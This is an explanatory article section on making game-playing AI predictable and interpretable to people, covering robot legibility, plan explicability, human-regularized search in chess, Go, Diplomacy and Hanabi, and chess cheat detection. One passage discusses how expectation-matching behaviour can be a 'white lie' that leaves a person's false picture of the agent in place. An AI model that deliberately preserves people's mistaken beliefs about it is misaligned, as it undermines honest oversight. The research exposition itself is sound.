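If a computer maximises legibility alone, the robot's path can swing out without limit, so Dragan and Srinivasa cap C. When the cap takes effect, each step of the calculation improves legibility minus λC. The chess rule has the same form, but it sets the penalty against win probability instead of clarity about the goal.

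The researchers tested the theory on 432 people recruited online, who watched a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reach for one of two targets. Viewers identified the goal sooner from the legible paths. On a scale that rewarded early correct answers, they averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation between viewers. The predictable paths matched expectations better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. The cost function had assumed expectations about HERB that viewers did not hold. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would move, all five imagined different paths. One expected it to move a single joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the other object.

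A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied the cap on exaggeration. Raising it made the goal clearer up to a point and then stopped helping. The researchers then showed 90 people only the first half of the movement. Viewers were more confident with a moderate detour than with a very large one, and the very large detour led more of them to believe the robot was heading for neither target.

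Chess researchers do not have to guess a cost function, because a predictor can learn what players do from millions of games. But the robot experiments also show that the four scores do not measure how clearly a move reveals the player's plan. Both chess players know that the goal is to win, so an onlooker has to infer the plan. A routine developing move may suit five different plans, while a slightly unusual pawn advance may suit only one and so reveal it. An engine penalised only for surprisal will tend towards routine moves, which can make its plan harder to see. A clear plan does not guarantee better oversight, however. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites evidence that legible motion increases people's trust and comfort, but notes that its effects on the corrections they give a robot remain largely unexplored.

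### Plans that match expectations, and explanations that change them

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University studied the same problem for plans made up of separate actions. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) defines a plan's explicability as a number from 0 to 1, based on how people label its actions with the tasks they think the robot is carrying out. Later work replaced these labels with a comparison between two models of the task, the robot's own and the one the person attributes to it. There, a plan is explicable if it is close to the best plan under the person's model.

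When the models differ, the robot can either follow the plan the person expects or change the person's model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the second option with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking the arm looks like a wasted step to someone who doesn't know this. The robot only has to add one fact to the person's model, that moving requires a tucked arm, and its plan becomes the best one under the corrected model. The researchers call the smallest set of corrections that achieves this a minimally complete explanation. A computer finds it by searching through possible models, changing one fact at a time. However, another fact that the person learns later may make the plan look wrong again.

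Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two options. Their planner minimises

number of facts explained + α × extra cost of the plan.

When α is zero, the robot chooses the plan that needs the least explanation, and as α gets high, it follows its own best plan and explains as much as necessary. In one example, a robot searches a collapsed building while its commander looks at an outdated map. The robot can take a newly opened passage and report three changes to the map, or clear some rubble on a more familiar route and report one change.

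In a test of this method, 27 people judged whether routes on a map were the best available and could give up a few points for an explanation. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts of explanation. Compromise routes cost 8.5 and needed one fact, and fully expected routes cost 16 and needed none. Participants asked for explanations about as often for the compromise routes as for the robot's best routes, because both looked wrong on their maps. If chess players react similarly, making a move somewhat less surprising may not help unless they would accept the new move without question. This is only suggestive, because there were just 25 compromise cases. Participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was the best one on their map, which they could have worked out but were not sure of.

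Those requests point to model reconciliation's assumption that a person can find the best plan once the facts are right. This assumption fails in chess, where a player already knows the rules, the goal and the position of every piece, yet may still not understand the engine's move. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) names people's limited powers of inference, alongside differences between models, as a root cause of the need for explanation. In chess, limited inference is almost the only cause, because the player has no facts to correct.

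*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) is a closer match. It treats a less expert user's model as a simplified version of the planner's. An explanation then restores only the details the user needs. For a chess player, the missing detail might be one line showing why the natural move loses a pawn.

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) combines the robotics and planning ideas. In it, an observer holds several hypotheses about the agent, including one that the agent follows an unknown model under which every action is equally likely. Behaviour is explicable to the extent that this last hypothesis stays improbable.

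A chess version shows how quickly belief can shift. Suppose an onlooker initially thinks there is a 5% chance that an engine is playing by ideas the onlooker does not have, and that there are 30 legal moves. If the engine plays a move with a probability of 0.02 under the onlooker's own ideas, such as move A, the 5% rises only to 8%. If the move's probability is 1 in 10,000, it jumps to 95%. The onlooker then stops trying to fit the move into a familiar plan, much as the viewers of the most exaggerated reach decided that the robot was reaching for neither object.

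This calculation assumes that people expect an engine to play as they would. Maia predicts what a 1500-rated player would do, but that player may expect something different from an engine. Someone who knows that an engine is playing may expect surprising moves. Surprisal under a skill-matched predictor is therefore a better measure of whether players could have found a move themselves than of how much it will startle them.

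Sreedharan and colleagues also point out that behaviour designed to match expectations can be a kind of white lie, because it leaves a mistaken belief in place. An engine that plays B to suit a 1500-rated player confirms the player's impression that B is the best move. Choosing the most expected of the moves the engine rates equally best would not lower the win probability, but they regard even that as a lie by omission if it preserves the person's false picture of the agent. A player who wants to improve may learn more from seeing A with an explanation, while a player who is about to take over the game is better off with B.

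## Experiments between programs: what predictability costs in strength

An engine penalized for surprising moves starts at full strength and plays more like a person as the penalty rises. Researchers can also start with a network that imitates people, add search, and see how much strength it gains before its moves stop looking human. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) did this in chess and Go in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, and found that at first the network gets stronger without its moves becoming less human-like.

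### Search with a pull towards human moves

Tree search of the kind AlphaGo used already contains such a pull, in its bonus for humanlike moves. Jacob and colleagues write the bonus as

c × p(a) × √n / (1 + N(a)).

Here p(a) and N(a) are again the move's human probability and its number of visits, n is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant that the researcher chooses. When the search ends, the program's policy gives each move a probability equal to its share of the visits. The higher c is, the more the visits follow the human probabilities rather than the evaluations.

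Grill and colleagues proved in 2020 that these visit shares approximately solve a tidier problem. They come close to the policy q that maximises

Σ q(a) V(a) − λ × (KL divergence between q and the human policy p),

where V(a) is the value of the move. The first term rewards strong moves and the second penalises departures from human habits. The size of the penalty, λ, works out at about c/√n, so the pull weakens as the search gets longer. Jacob and colleagues ran 50 simulations per move, which makes λ about c/7 on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

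Tree search implicitly uses the divergence of the human policy from the program's. For other games Jacob and colleagues used the divergence of the program's policy from the human one, and they report that the choice made little practical difference. The second version has an exact solution that is easy to read. With V in points of win probability and the divergence in bits,

q(a) is proportional to p(a) × 2^(V(a)/λ).

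The program starts from the human probabilities, doubles a move's weight for every λ points of win probability it offers, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The effect of each setting can be seen in the invented position where move A wins 70% of the time, B 66%, and the other moves (treated here as one) 60%.

| λ (points per bit) | Move A | Move B | Other moves | Average win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
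| unlimited (human policy) | 2% | 50% | 48% | 63.2% |
| 10 | 3% | 59% | 38% | 63.9% |
| 2 | 13% | 78% | 9% | 65.9% |
| 0.86 | 50% | 50% | under 1% | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% | under 1% | 69.6% |
| 0 (pure engine) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70.0% |

The penalised policy is equally likely to play A or B at 0.86 points per bit, the same value at which an engine that simply subtracts surprisal switches from one to the other. Unlike that engine, the policy shifts gradually. At λ = 2 it already scores 2.7 points more than the human policy, mostly because it plays B more often and the weaker moves less. Players already chose B most often, so gaining this much strength takes very few surprising moves.

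The penalty also limits how much win probability the program can lose. If the program had played the best move every time, its penalty would have been λ times that move's surprisal. It chose a policy that scores at least as well after the penalty, so it cannot have given up more win probability than that amount. At λ = 0.5 the limit is 0.5 × 5.6 = 2.8 points, and the actual loss is 0.4. Jacob and colleagues prove a related result for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. When both sides use their method, either side can gain at most λ times the surprisal of the action that the human policy rates least likely by switching to another policy. These guarantees assume that the program's evaluations are right, and they become weak when the best move is one that people almost never play.

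### Stronger and more humanlike at once

For chess, Jacob and colleagues added search to three of the Maia networks. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from the next two years. They measured how often the program's most likely move matched the human's. Then, at each setting, they ran 1,000 games between the network with search and the same network without it. The win rates below count a draw as half a win.

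| c | Chess: match with players rated 1900 | Chess: win rate against Maia1900 alone | Go: match with professionals | Go: win rate against the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

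Lowering c improves both columns at every step down to c = 2. At c = 1, the program wins more than nine games in ten against the plain network and still predicts people better than that network does. It predicts them worse only at c = 0.5. The gains in accuracy are small, at 1.1 points in chess and 0.7 in Go, but the standard error is about 0.1 points, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found instead that search made Maia's predictions much worse. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier test's use of a standard engine's parameters, which are tuned for winning.

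Some search helps because people search too. If a natural-looking capture loses a piece two moves later, many players will notice and reject it, and a light search rejects it for the same reason. As c falls, the search begins to act on smaller differences in value, including ones that no player at that level would notice. Beyond that point, added strength comes from moves that people don't find, so the program's play becomes less like theirs as it gets stronger.

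Several of the results fit this account. Search improves predictions more for stronger players. For players rated 1100, the best setting adds only 0.2 points of accuracy, and c = 2 already does worse than no search. The improvement also grows with thinking time. For players rated 1900, search adds 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games that start with 15 minutes and add 15 seconds per move, although the second figure is rough because there are few slow games. Each Maia network also gains even more from search when predicting players stronger than those it was trained on, perhaps because improving at chess is a little like searching more.

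The extra accuracy extends beyond the top move, which matters for anyone using such a program to measure surprise. By adjusting how they derived probabilities from the search, Jacob and colleagues lowered the average surprisal of the human moves from about 2.08 bits to 2.05 for Maia1900, and from 2.00 bits to 1.96 for the Go network.

The table allows a rough estimate of the trade-off between strength and move-matching accuracy on the part of the curve where one exists. A win rate of 88.0% corresponds to a lead of about 350 rating points over the plain network, and 94.4% to about 490. Moving from c = 0.5 back to c = 2 therefore lowers strength by about 140 rating points and raises move-matching accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

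That trade-off was measured well below the level of the best engines. The opponent was an imitation network that picked moves at random according to its probabilities, which makes it prone to blunders. (With the randomness turned down on both sides, the program with search still won 86.1% at c = 2.) Maia1900 plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates in all but the fastest games, so much of the gain from search makes up for the imitation's weakness. Jacob and colleagues did not play the improved version against people or a top engine. In Go, they tested three versions of KataGo, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman, which matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of the professionals' moves, compared with 58.5% for the best humanlike search. That search and a superhuman engine are about 15 points apart in accuracy and far apart in strength, and the experiment did not measure how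 accuracy changes with strength between them.

### Diplomacy, where the other players' expectations matter

In Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, whether a move is good can depend on whether other players expected it. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write orders for all their units in secret, then reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and hardly anyone gets far without such help. In the "no-press" version players may not talk, so they have to signal and recognise alliances through their moves. A player's score is the square of their final number of centres divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players, so the average score is one seventh, or 14.3%.

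Ordinary tree search doesn't work when players move simultaneously, so Jacob and colleagues wrote a new algorithm, piKL, that applies the same penalty. For each player, it takes up to 30 likely sets of orders from a network trained on human games. It then runs many rounds. In each, every simulated player shifts towards the orders that would have done well against the others' choices so far, while the penalty pulls it back towards the human network's probabilities. The policy is the average over all rounds.

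With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the plain imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of it. With λ at 0.001, it predicted people less well than the imitation network but better than search with no penalty, and scored about 5% more than that search. A small penalty therefore added strength in Diplomacy, whereas in chess the penalty always weakened play somewhat compared with freer search. The difference was modest when the researchers drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight programs. In that test piKL averaged 32.9% and the best unpenalised search 31.3%, with standard errors of 0.7 points.

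In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) also applied the penalty during training. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself, with every simulated player penalized for departing from the human network. The value of λ varied among these players, so some stayed close to human habits while others mostly pursued their own score, which gave the agent a range of partners and rivals to prepare for. When choosing its own orders, Diplodocus used a very low λ, so it played nearly the best reply it could find to the humanlike play it expected from others.

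The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Two of the four programs were versions of Diplodocus trained with penalties of different strengths. The third, BRBot, had learned the best response to a fixed imitation of human play, with no penalty on its own choices. The fourth, DORA, had learned entirely from games against itself. The rankings cover the 43 players, human and program, with at least five games.

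| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (stronger penalties) | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low (weaker penalties) | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

DORA scored slightly less than an average player in games with six people, although the same method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. Its style of play suited games with copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues found that programs trained without the penalty moved further from human play as training went on.

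The margins in the table are standard errors, so the top rankings are uncertain. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is much harder to attribute to chance. The contractor running the games ended many of the first 80 or so earlier than the rules allowed.

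The two agents differ in more than the penalty, since DORA was not trained on any human games. Games between programs help separate the causes. Against a varied population of earlier agents, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 29% and 28%, and DORA averaged 13%. A version of DORA that started from a human-trained network and then learned freely reached only 15%. Another version with the same start, whose learned choice of moves did not influence the self-play games, reached 20%. Starting from human play therefore helped little by itself, and most of the benefit came from staying close to it.

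Three expert players also judged the programs from records of the tournament, without knowing which was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three named a version of it as the program they would most like to cooperate with. The panel was small, but its answers are evidence that people experienced the humanlike agents as better allies as well as higher scorers.

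The Diplomacy results have limited relevance to chess because the games have different rules. In Diplomacy, an order to support an ally achieves nothing if the ally doesn't expect it, so predictability is part of a move's strength. An ordinary chess player has no ally to coordinate with, so researchers have to add one to study the same question in chess.

### Chess with a weaker partner

Hamade and colleagues used two team games. Each team pairs a strong engine, the senior, with a Maia network that plays like a club player, the junior. The partners cannot confer. Both teams have the same junior, so a team can gain an advantage only through its senior.

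In the first game, a coin flip before every turn decides whether the senior or the junior makes the team's move, so the junior may have to continue a plan the senior started. The game directly tests handoff robustness, meaning how much of a strong player's performance remains when a weaker one takes over parts of the task.

The second game is hand-and-brain, a variant that people play for fun. One partner, the brain, names a type of piece, such as "knight", and the other, the hand, chooses a move with a piece of that type. Here the senior is the brain and the junior is the hand, so the junior chooses every move within the type the senior names.

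A normal engine is poorly suited to either game because it evaluates each move as if it would choose all the later ones itself. In the invented position, B is the better move once the chance of a handover exceeds one third, but a normal engine would still choose A even when a coin flip decides who moves next.

Hand-and-brain separates the two kinds of judgement even more sharply. Suppose the best move is a knight move that wins 70% of the time. Told to move a knight, the junior would find it only 30% of the time, and its other knight moves would win 45%. Naming the knight therefore gives the team a 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 45 = 52.5% chance of winning. If the best rook move wins only 64%, but the junior would find it 80% of the time and its other rook moves would win 55%, naming the rook gives the team a 62.2% chance. A brain that names the piece it would move itself lowers the team's chance of winning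 by almost ten percentage points.

Hamade and colleagues built three seniors that take the junior into account, each in a different way:

- **Tree** changes the search. Some of the moves in its simulated continuations come from the junior's predicted choices instead of from the engine.
- **Expector** looks only a short distance ahead. It works out what the weaker players would probably do next and picks the option with the highest average win probability.
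- **Attuned** learns from experience. Its network trains on team games played alongside the junior, so it can adapt to the junior's habits without calculating them afresh at each turn.

Tree and Expector need a model of the junior while they play, whereas Attuned needs one only during training. If the junior changes, Tree and Expector can in principle switch to a new model at once, but Attuned would have to train again.

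In the team games, all three agents outperformed Leela, the strong engine from which the researchers started, when each side had the same junior. Expector's team had the highest score, 66.5% against Leela's team in the coin-flip game, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 120 points. Without juniors, none of the three agents scored more than 14% against Leela, which puts each of them at least 315 points behind it.

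So an agent can be much weaker than Leela by itself and still be a better senior. However, the 315 points don't measure only the strength given up for compatibility. An agent that looks only a few moves ahead would lose to a full search whatever it was trying to achieve, and a better-built agent might give up less. Whether the weaker agent is the better senior also depends on how often the junior moves. If the coin gave the senior 99 turns in 100, Leela's extra strength would presumably matter more than any adjustment to the junior, and at some point in between the two kinds of senior would be equal. Plotting team score against the junior's share of the moves would show where.

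### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

A team with a compatible senior can win for reasons largely unrelated to its own junior. The opposing team also has a junior, which makes about half of that team's moves in the coin-flip game, and a senior that can predict club players' mistakes can set traps for it.

For example, suppose a trap leaves the team's chances at 62% against the right reply and 90% if the opponent falls for it, which the opposing junior does 40% of the time. If the junior replies, the trap is worth 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 90 = 73.2%. If the coin gives the reply to the opposing senior, the trap is worth 62%. The average is 67.6%, which beats a solid move worth 66% against any reply. Leela would reject the trap because it evaluates moves as if the opponent always finds the right reply.

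Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects, which they call tricking and helping. An agent tricks when its moves lead the opposing junior into worse mistakes, and helps when its own junior plays better after those moves. An agent limited to tricking scored 62.5% and one limited to helping scored 57.0%, where 50% is an even score. Not every agent helped its own junior, although all of them did well in the team games.

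Only helping bears on whether a weaker player can follow a stronger one, because it corresponds to continuable moves. Tricking uses the same knowledge of human weaknesses to produce positions that a weaker player handles badly. The 57.0% for helping alone, equivalent to about 50 rating points, is therefore a better guide to the value of followable moves in this setting than the headline 66.5%. A cleaner experiment would match the team against a single engine of middling strength. The opposing side would then have no junior to trick, so any advantage over a team led by Leela could not come from tricking.

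Expector's rule is to maximise the average win probability given what everyone is likely to do. It does not include any requirement to be clear or considerate, so whether it produces helpful moves or traps depends on whether the player it is anticipating is a partner or an opponent. A designer who wants only helpful moves has to leave the opponent's weaknesses out of the calculation, as the version limited to helping does.

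### Other partners

An agent built around one model of a club player might have learned that model's peculiarities. Hamade and colleagues therefore tried other juniors, including 23 models of individual players, each imitating one person's games. Teams with a compatible senior won by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23. If the agents had no real advantage, about one of the 23 results would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. In the other five cases, the agents may still have had an advantage too small to reach significance in a limited number of games.

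The advantage did not carry over to a junior with a different style of play. Club players make many of the same mistakes, so an agent compatible with one of them is compatible with most of the others, but not with weak partners in general. An agent that expects human-like errors benefits little from that knowledge when its partner errs differently, as weakened versions of Stockfish do. The predictor therefore has to match the kind of mistakes the partner makes as well as the partner's rating.

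No human took part in any of these games, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. People can play the games, though. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes a study in which participants played hand-and-brain with an AI partner on Chess.com, sometimes as the hand and sometimes as the brain. The study examined how people switch between the two roles, so it does not show whether a compatible senior would help them more than an ordinary engine.

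### From model partners to human ones

The closest evidence on that point comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about what to play. A perfect game scores 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores nothing. A hint is useful only if the partner reads it as intended, so success depends heavily on shared conventions.

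*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares two agents trained on records of about 240,000 human games. The simpler one learns the best response to a network that imitates people. Such an agent can find odd moves that draw good replies from the imitation but would only confuse a person. The other agent, piKL3, uses a penalty for departing from human play at three stages. It first generates model partners of varying skill, then learns to respond to them while staying close to human play, and finally uses search during the game to avoid disastrous mistakes.

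The simpler agent averaged 23.2 points with its model partner but only 16.7 with 56 human volunteers of mixed skill. piKL3's score fell by a similar amount, from about 23 points with its own model partners to 17.2 with the volunteers. Part of the drop reflects the volunteers' inexperience, since 19 of them were beginners or had just learned the rules. Still, an agent's scores with a model of a person are a poor guide to its scores with actual people, and all the results for the chess teams come from play with models.

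The difference between the two agents in that experiment was well within the margin of error. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues had expert players alternate between the agents for up to 20 games. The experts averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the simpler agent, and played a perfect game 32% of the time compared with 23%. If the agents were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time for the average score and 6% of the time for perfect games. The human penalty probably improved the partnership, but the evidence is weaker than in Diplomacy.

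The first experiment also had human seniors, in effect, because every volunteer played one game with an expert who had spent more than 500 hours on Hanabi. Volunteers who were experts themselves averaged 23.1 points in these games, compared with 19.3 with piKL3. Beginners averaged 9.1 with the experts, 14.8 with the simpler agent and 14.5 with piKL3. The groups were small, with 14 experts and 17 beginners, and the standard errors for the beginners' scores are between 2 and 3 points. But the pattern resembles Leela's among the chess seniors, in that players who were excellent with partners like themselves did worse with weak partners than programs that had learned from ordinary players' games.

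## Predictions in use: cheating detection and game review

Chess officials already rely on predictions of how a player of a given rating would move, which help them catch players who secretly consult an engine. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the leading method. Chess sites and apps use similar predictions to choose which moves from a finished game to show the player.

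### From a rating to a z-score

Regan's method compares how often a player chose the engine's preferred move with how often a player of that rating is expected to. Regan (2025), in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, gives the expected rates for the engine Stockfish 16. A player rated 2100 should match it on about 50% of moves. The rate rises only from 39% at a rating of 1400, an ordinary club player, to 61% at 2800, among the world's best. The range is narrow partly because everyone finds forced or obvious moves. If 20% of positions have such a move, the rate on the rest rises from about 24% to 51% over the same ratings.

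The number of matching moves an honest player makes varies by chance, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If each of n moves has a chance p of matching, the standard deviation (the typical size of this variation) is √(n × p × (1 − p)). The z-score is the number of matches minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation.

In an invented example, a player rated 2100 matches the engine on 125 of 200 moves, when the expected number is 100. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so z is 25 / 7.1, or about 3.5. Under the bell curve, an honest player has about a one in 5,000 chance of matching the engine that often. The table shows how the result changes if the player matches at the same 62.5% rate over fewer or more moves.

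| Moves (invented figures) | Expected matches | Actual matches | z | Chance for an honest player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 25 | 1.6 | 1 in 18 |
| 200 | 100 | 125 | 3.5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 250 | 5.0 | 1 in 3.5 million |

The excess grows in proportion to the number of moves, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root. A modest excess per game is therefore weak evidence after one game but much stronger evidence after ten.

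A single improbable move is weak evidence of cheating. If every game contains one winning move that players at that level find once in 1,000 games, honest players will find about 100 of these moves in 100,000 games. In *KataGo v1.15.x*, the forum thread that announced the Human SL network for Go, a KataGo developer proposes estimating a player's rank from all of their moves, by adding up the logarithms of the network's probabilities for those moves once for each rank and favouring the rank with the highest total. The developer also suggests giving less weight to extremely surprising moves, because the network may be least reliable there.

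### Allowing for the positions a player faced

Regan uses two tests. A screening test puts every player in a tournament on the coin-toss scale, where 50 is the expected score and 5 is the standard deviation. Its results can be ready within an hour of the games finishing, but it compares players against broad averages. The full test takes hours per game and estimates the probability of each move in each position.

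Players who get the full test after a high screening score most often turn out to have had unusually clear-cut positions. If such positions gave the 2100-rated player in the example a 56% chance of matching on each move instead of 50%, the expected number of matches would be 112, and z would drop from 3.5 to about 1.9.

The full test needs a skill-matched predictor, but Regan's differs from Maia. Regan and Haworth introduced the approach in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011). It converts a strong engine's evaluations of the legal moves into probabilities, using two numbers that describe the player. Sensitivity describes how well the player distinguishes moves of similar value, and consistency describes how reliably the player avoids large mistakes. In *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, Regan and Biswas deliberately removed almost everything specific to chess from the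 model. It should therefore give a natural recapture and an awkward retreat the same probability if the engine evaluates them alike, whereas Maia can learn that people overlook the retreat.

The full test combines three comparisons. The first counts how often the player's moves match the engine's first choice. The second also accepts any move the engine rates as equally good. The third measures how much value the player's moves lost, with errors counting for less when one side is far ahead. A position from the 2023 US Championship shows why the first comparison isn't enough. The engine rated 14 moves exactly equal, and the player chose one that wasn't first on the engine's list, so the move counted as a match on the second comparison but not on the first.

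That position also exposes a weakness in how the model measures difficulty. In the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 5A*, a set of seminar notes, Regan defines a position's difficulty as the loss the model predicts for a player of the given rating:

difficulty = Σ p(m) × (expected score lost by playing move m).

Apart from the scale, this is the gain from playing the best move instead of the player's probable choices. In the earlier example, that gain was 6.8 points for move A. With 14 equally good moves, the predicted loss is close to zero. The position gets a weight below 0.02, compared with 1 for an average position, although Regan does not consider this position trivial.

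Regan's formula does not capture whether a move leads to a position where only one reply holds the draw. He gives the example of defending with a rook against a rook and bishop, where the engine may rate many moves as draws even though some leave the defender one mistake from losing. The model therefore overrates the quality of play in many long endgames, which is one reason Regan normally stops counting at move 60. A score based on how well the player could continue would reflect this danger.

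Weighting positions by difficulty could help catch players who cheat only when much is at stake. But it also makes the total more variable, which makes it harder to catch players who copy every move. Regan did not use the weighting when tournaments moved online during the pandemic, because blatant copying was so common.

### False alarms and other evidence

Among 100,000 honest players, about 20 would reach the invented example's z-score of 3.5 by chance. Regan puts the yearly total of individual results in prize-giving tournaments at nearly 100,000, so a pool that large is realistic. In 2023 the screening test gave a score of 75, five standard deviations above normal, to a player rated in the 1400s who won only 4 points from 9 games. Luck alone should produce such a score about once in 35 years, so the screening averages may have been a poor fit for those games.

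The share of high scorers who cheated depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that about one player in 10,000 cheats in games played in person. In a field of 100,000, about 20 honest players would then score above 3.5, compared with at most 10 cheaters. Online, where the estimate is about one in 50, a field of the same size would include 2,000 cheaters, and still only about 20 honest players would score above 3.5. A player who scores that high is therefore probably innocent in person, but very probably guilty online if most cheaters score above 3.5.

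People often confuse the chance that an honest player would get such a score with the chance that a player who got it is honest. Regan's University at Buffalo talk *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess* calls the equation behind this error the "Most Mis-Applied Equation in Science".

The International Chess Federation (FIDE) sets its thresholds with these base rates in mind. The *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) approve only Regan's method and presume cheating above a z-score of 5.00 in person or 4.25 online. An honest player has about one chance in 3.5 million of exceeding the in-person threshold and one in almost 100,000 of exceeding the online one. FIDE estimates the odds of cheating at about 1,000 to 1 for a score at the online threshold. Once FIDE starts proceedings against a player above the threshold, the player must rebut the presumption.

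A score of 2.50 can support other evidence of cheating. Investigators consider physical evidence and witnesses' observations, and they can ask grandmasters for an opinion on the games. If they find a case, they report it to the Fair Play Commission, which votes on whether to send it to a separate ethics commission for judgement. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it is based only on someone playing better than expected for their rating.

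Statistics can still decide a case. The FIDE Ethics Commission first took them into account in cases 8/2015 and 2/2016, and found that without them it might not have been certain enough to convict. Accusers who bypass the procedure also face penalties. In July 2026 FIDE announced a two-year ban, with the second year suspended, for former world champion Vladimir Kramnik over public statements linking named players to cheating. The commission did not rule on whether Kramnik's statistical method was valid, because he had not fully disclosed it.

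High thresholds protect honest players but let careful cheats through. Someone who copies the engine on every move, when the expected rate is 50%, reaches a z-score of 5 after only 25 moves. A 2100-rated player who used hidden help to play like a 2800 would match 61% of the time and would need about 520 moves to reach the same score on move matching alone. Nine games can't supply that many, because Regan by default counts only moves 9 to 60. Help on one critical move per game would barely raise the z-score. The KataGo developer understands this to be why chess sites also look at thinking times, mouse movements and switching between windows.

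Regan can check that scores in large fields of players follow the bell curve, which is good evidence that the method works at scale for honest players. The share of cheaters it catches is much harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of who cheated.

### Predictable and random blunders

Predictors can sort bad moves as well as suspiciously good ones. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network to predict blunders. It was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, only 4 points less than when it also had details such as the players' ratings and remaining time, so most of the information it could use was in the position.

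The researchers also collected positions that players had reached more than ten times and predicted whether over 10% of those players had blundered. Their best network was right for 76.9% of about 119,000 test positions. They suggest this task is easier because grouping players reduces the noise in individual decisions. Almost all the positions came from openings or endgames, because exact middlegame positions rarely recur.

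Maia can also sometimes predict which mistake a player will make. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that it predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time even when the player makes a terrible blunder, such as losing the queen for nothing. A random guess among 30 legal moves would be right about 3% of the time. In one of their examples, the nine Maia networks predict that players stop choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move at a rating of about 1500.

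Anderson and colleagues propose using Maia's predictions to tell players which of their blunders were predictable and which were more random. A predictable blunder is one that others at the same level also make, so it gives the player something definite to study. A blunder to which Maia assigns a low probability is harder to interpret. It may be a momentary slip, or it may reflect a personal weakness that Maia does not capture because it averages over many players. Checking whether the player makes similar mistakes in other games would help distinguish the two.

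Top players also make predictable blunders. Yosha Chess' *Oracle* describes a program that lists the three most likely moves with their probabilities and evaluations, and adds the best move if it is not among them. In the last game of the 2023 World Championship, the program gave Ian Nepomniachtchi's losing queen move the highest probability, 37%. This is a single example chosen by the program's developer, so it illustrates the display but is weak evidence of accuracy.

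### Choosing what a player should review

The analysis board on the Maia website has a graph of how likely each move is at different ratings, next to Stockfish's evaluations, according to Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia Platform v1* (2025). Users can see from the graph roughly the rating at which players begin to prefer a move. A "blunder meter" shows how likely a player of the chosen rating is to make a good, passable or bad move. For the invented position with moves A and B, the meter might show a 52% chance of a good move and a 48% chance of a worse one. A scatter plot called the "move map" shows each move's popularity against its quality. The site's current model covers ratings from 600 to 2600, according to Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess*.

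KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests using the Human SL network to select the mistakes most worth a player's attention. Suppose a Go player makes two mistakes that an engine alone would rank equally, because each loses 8 points of win probability. Players of the same rank find the right move 5% of the time in the first position and 30% in the second. Among players a few ranks higher, the figures are 8% and 75%. Finding the right move as often as the stronger players do would gain an average of 8 × 0.03 = 0.24 points in the first position and 8 × 0.45 = 3.6 points in the second, so the second mistake is more worth studying.

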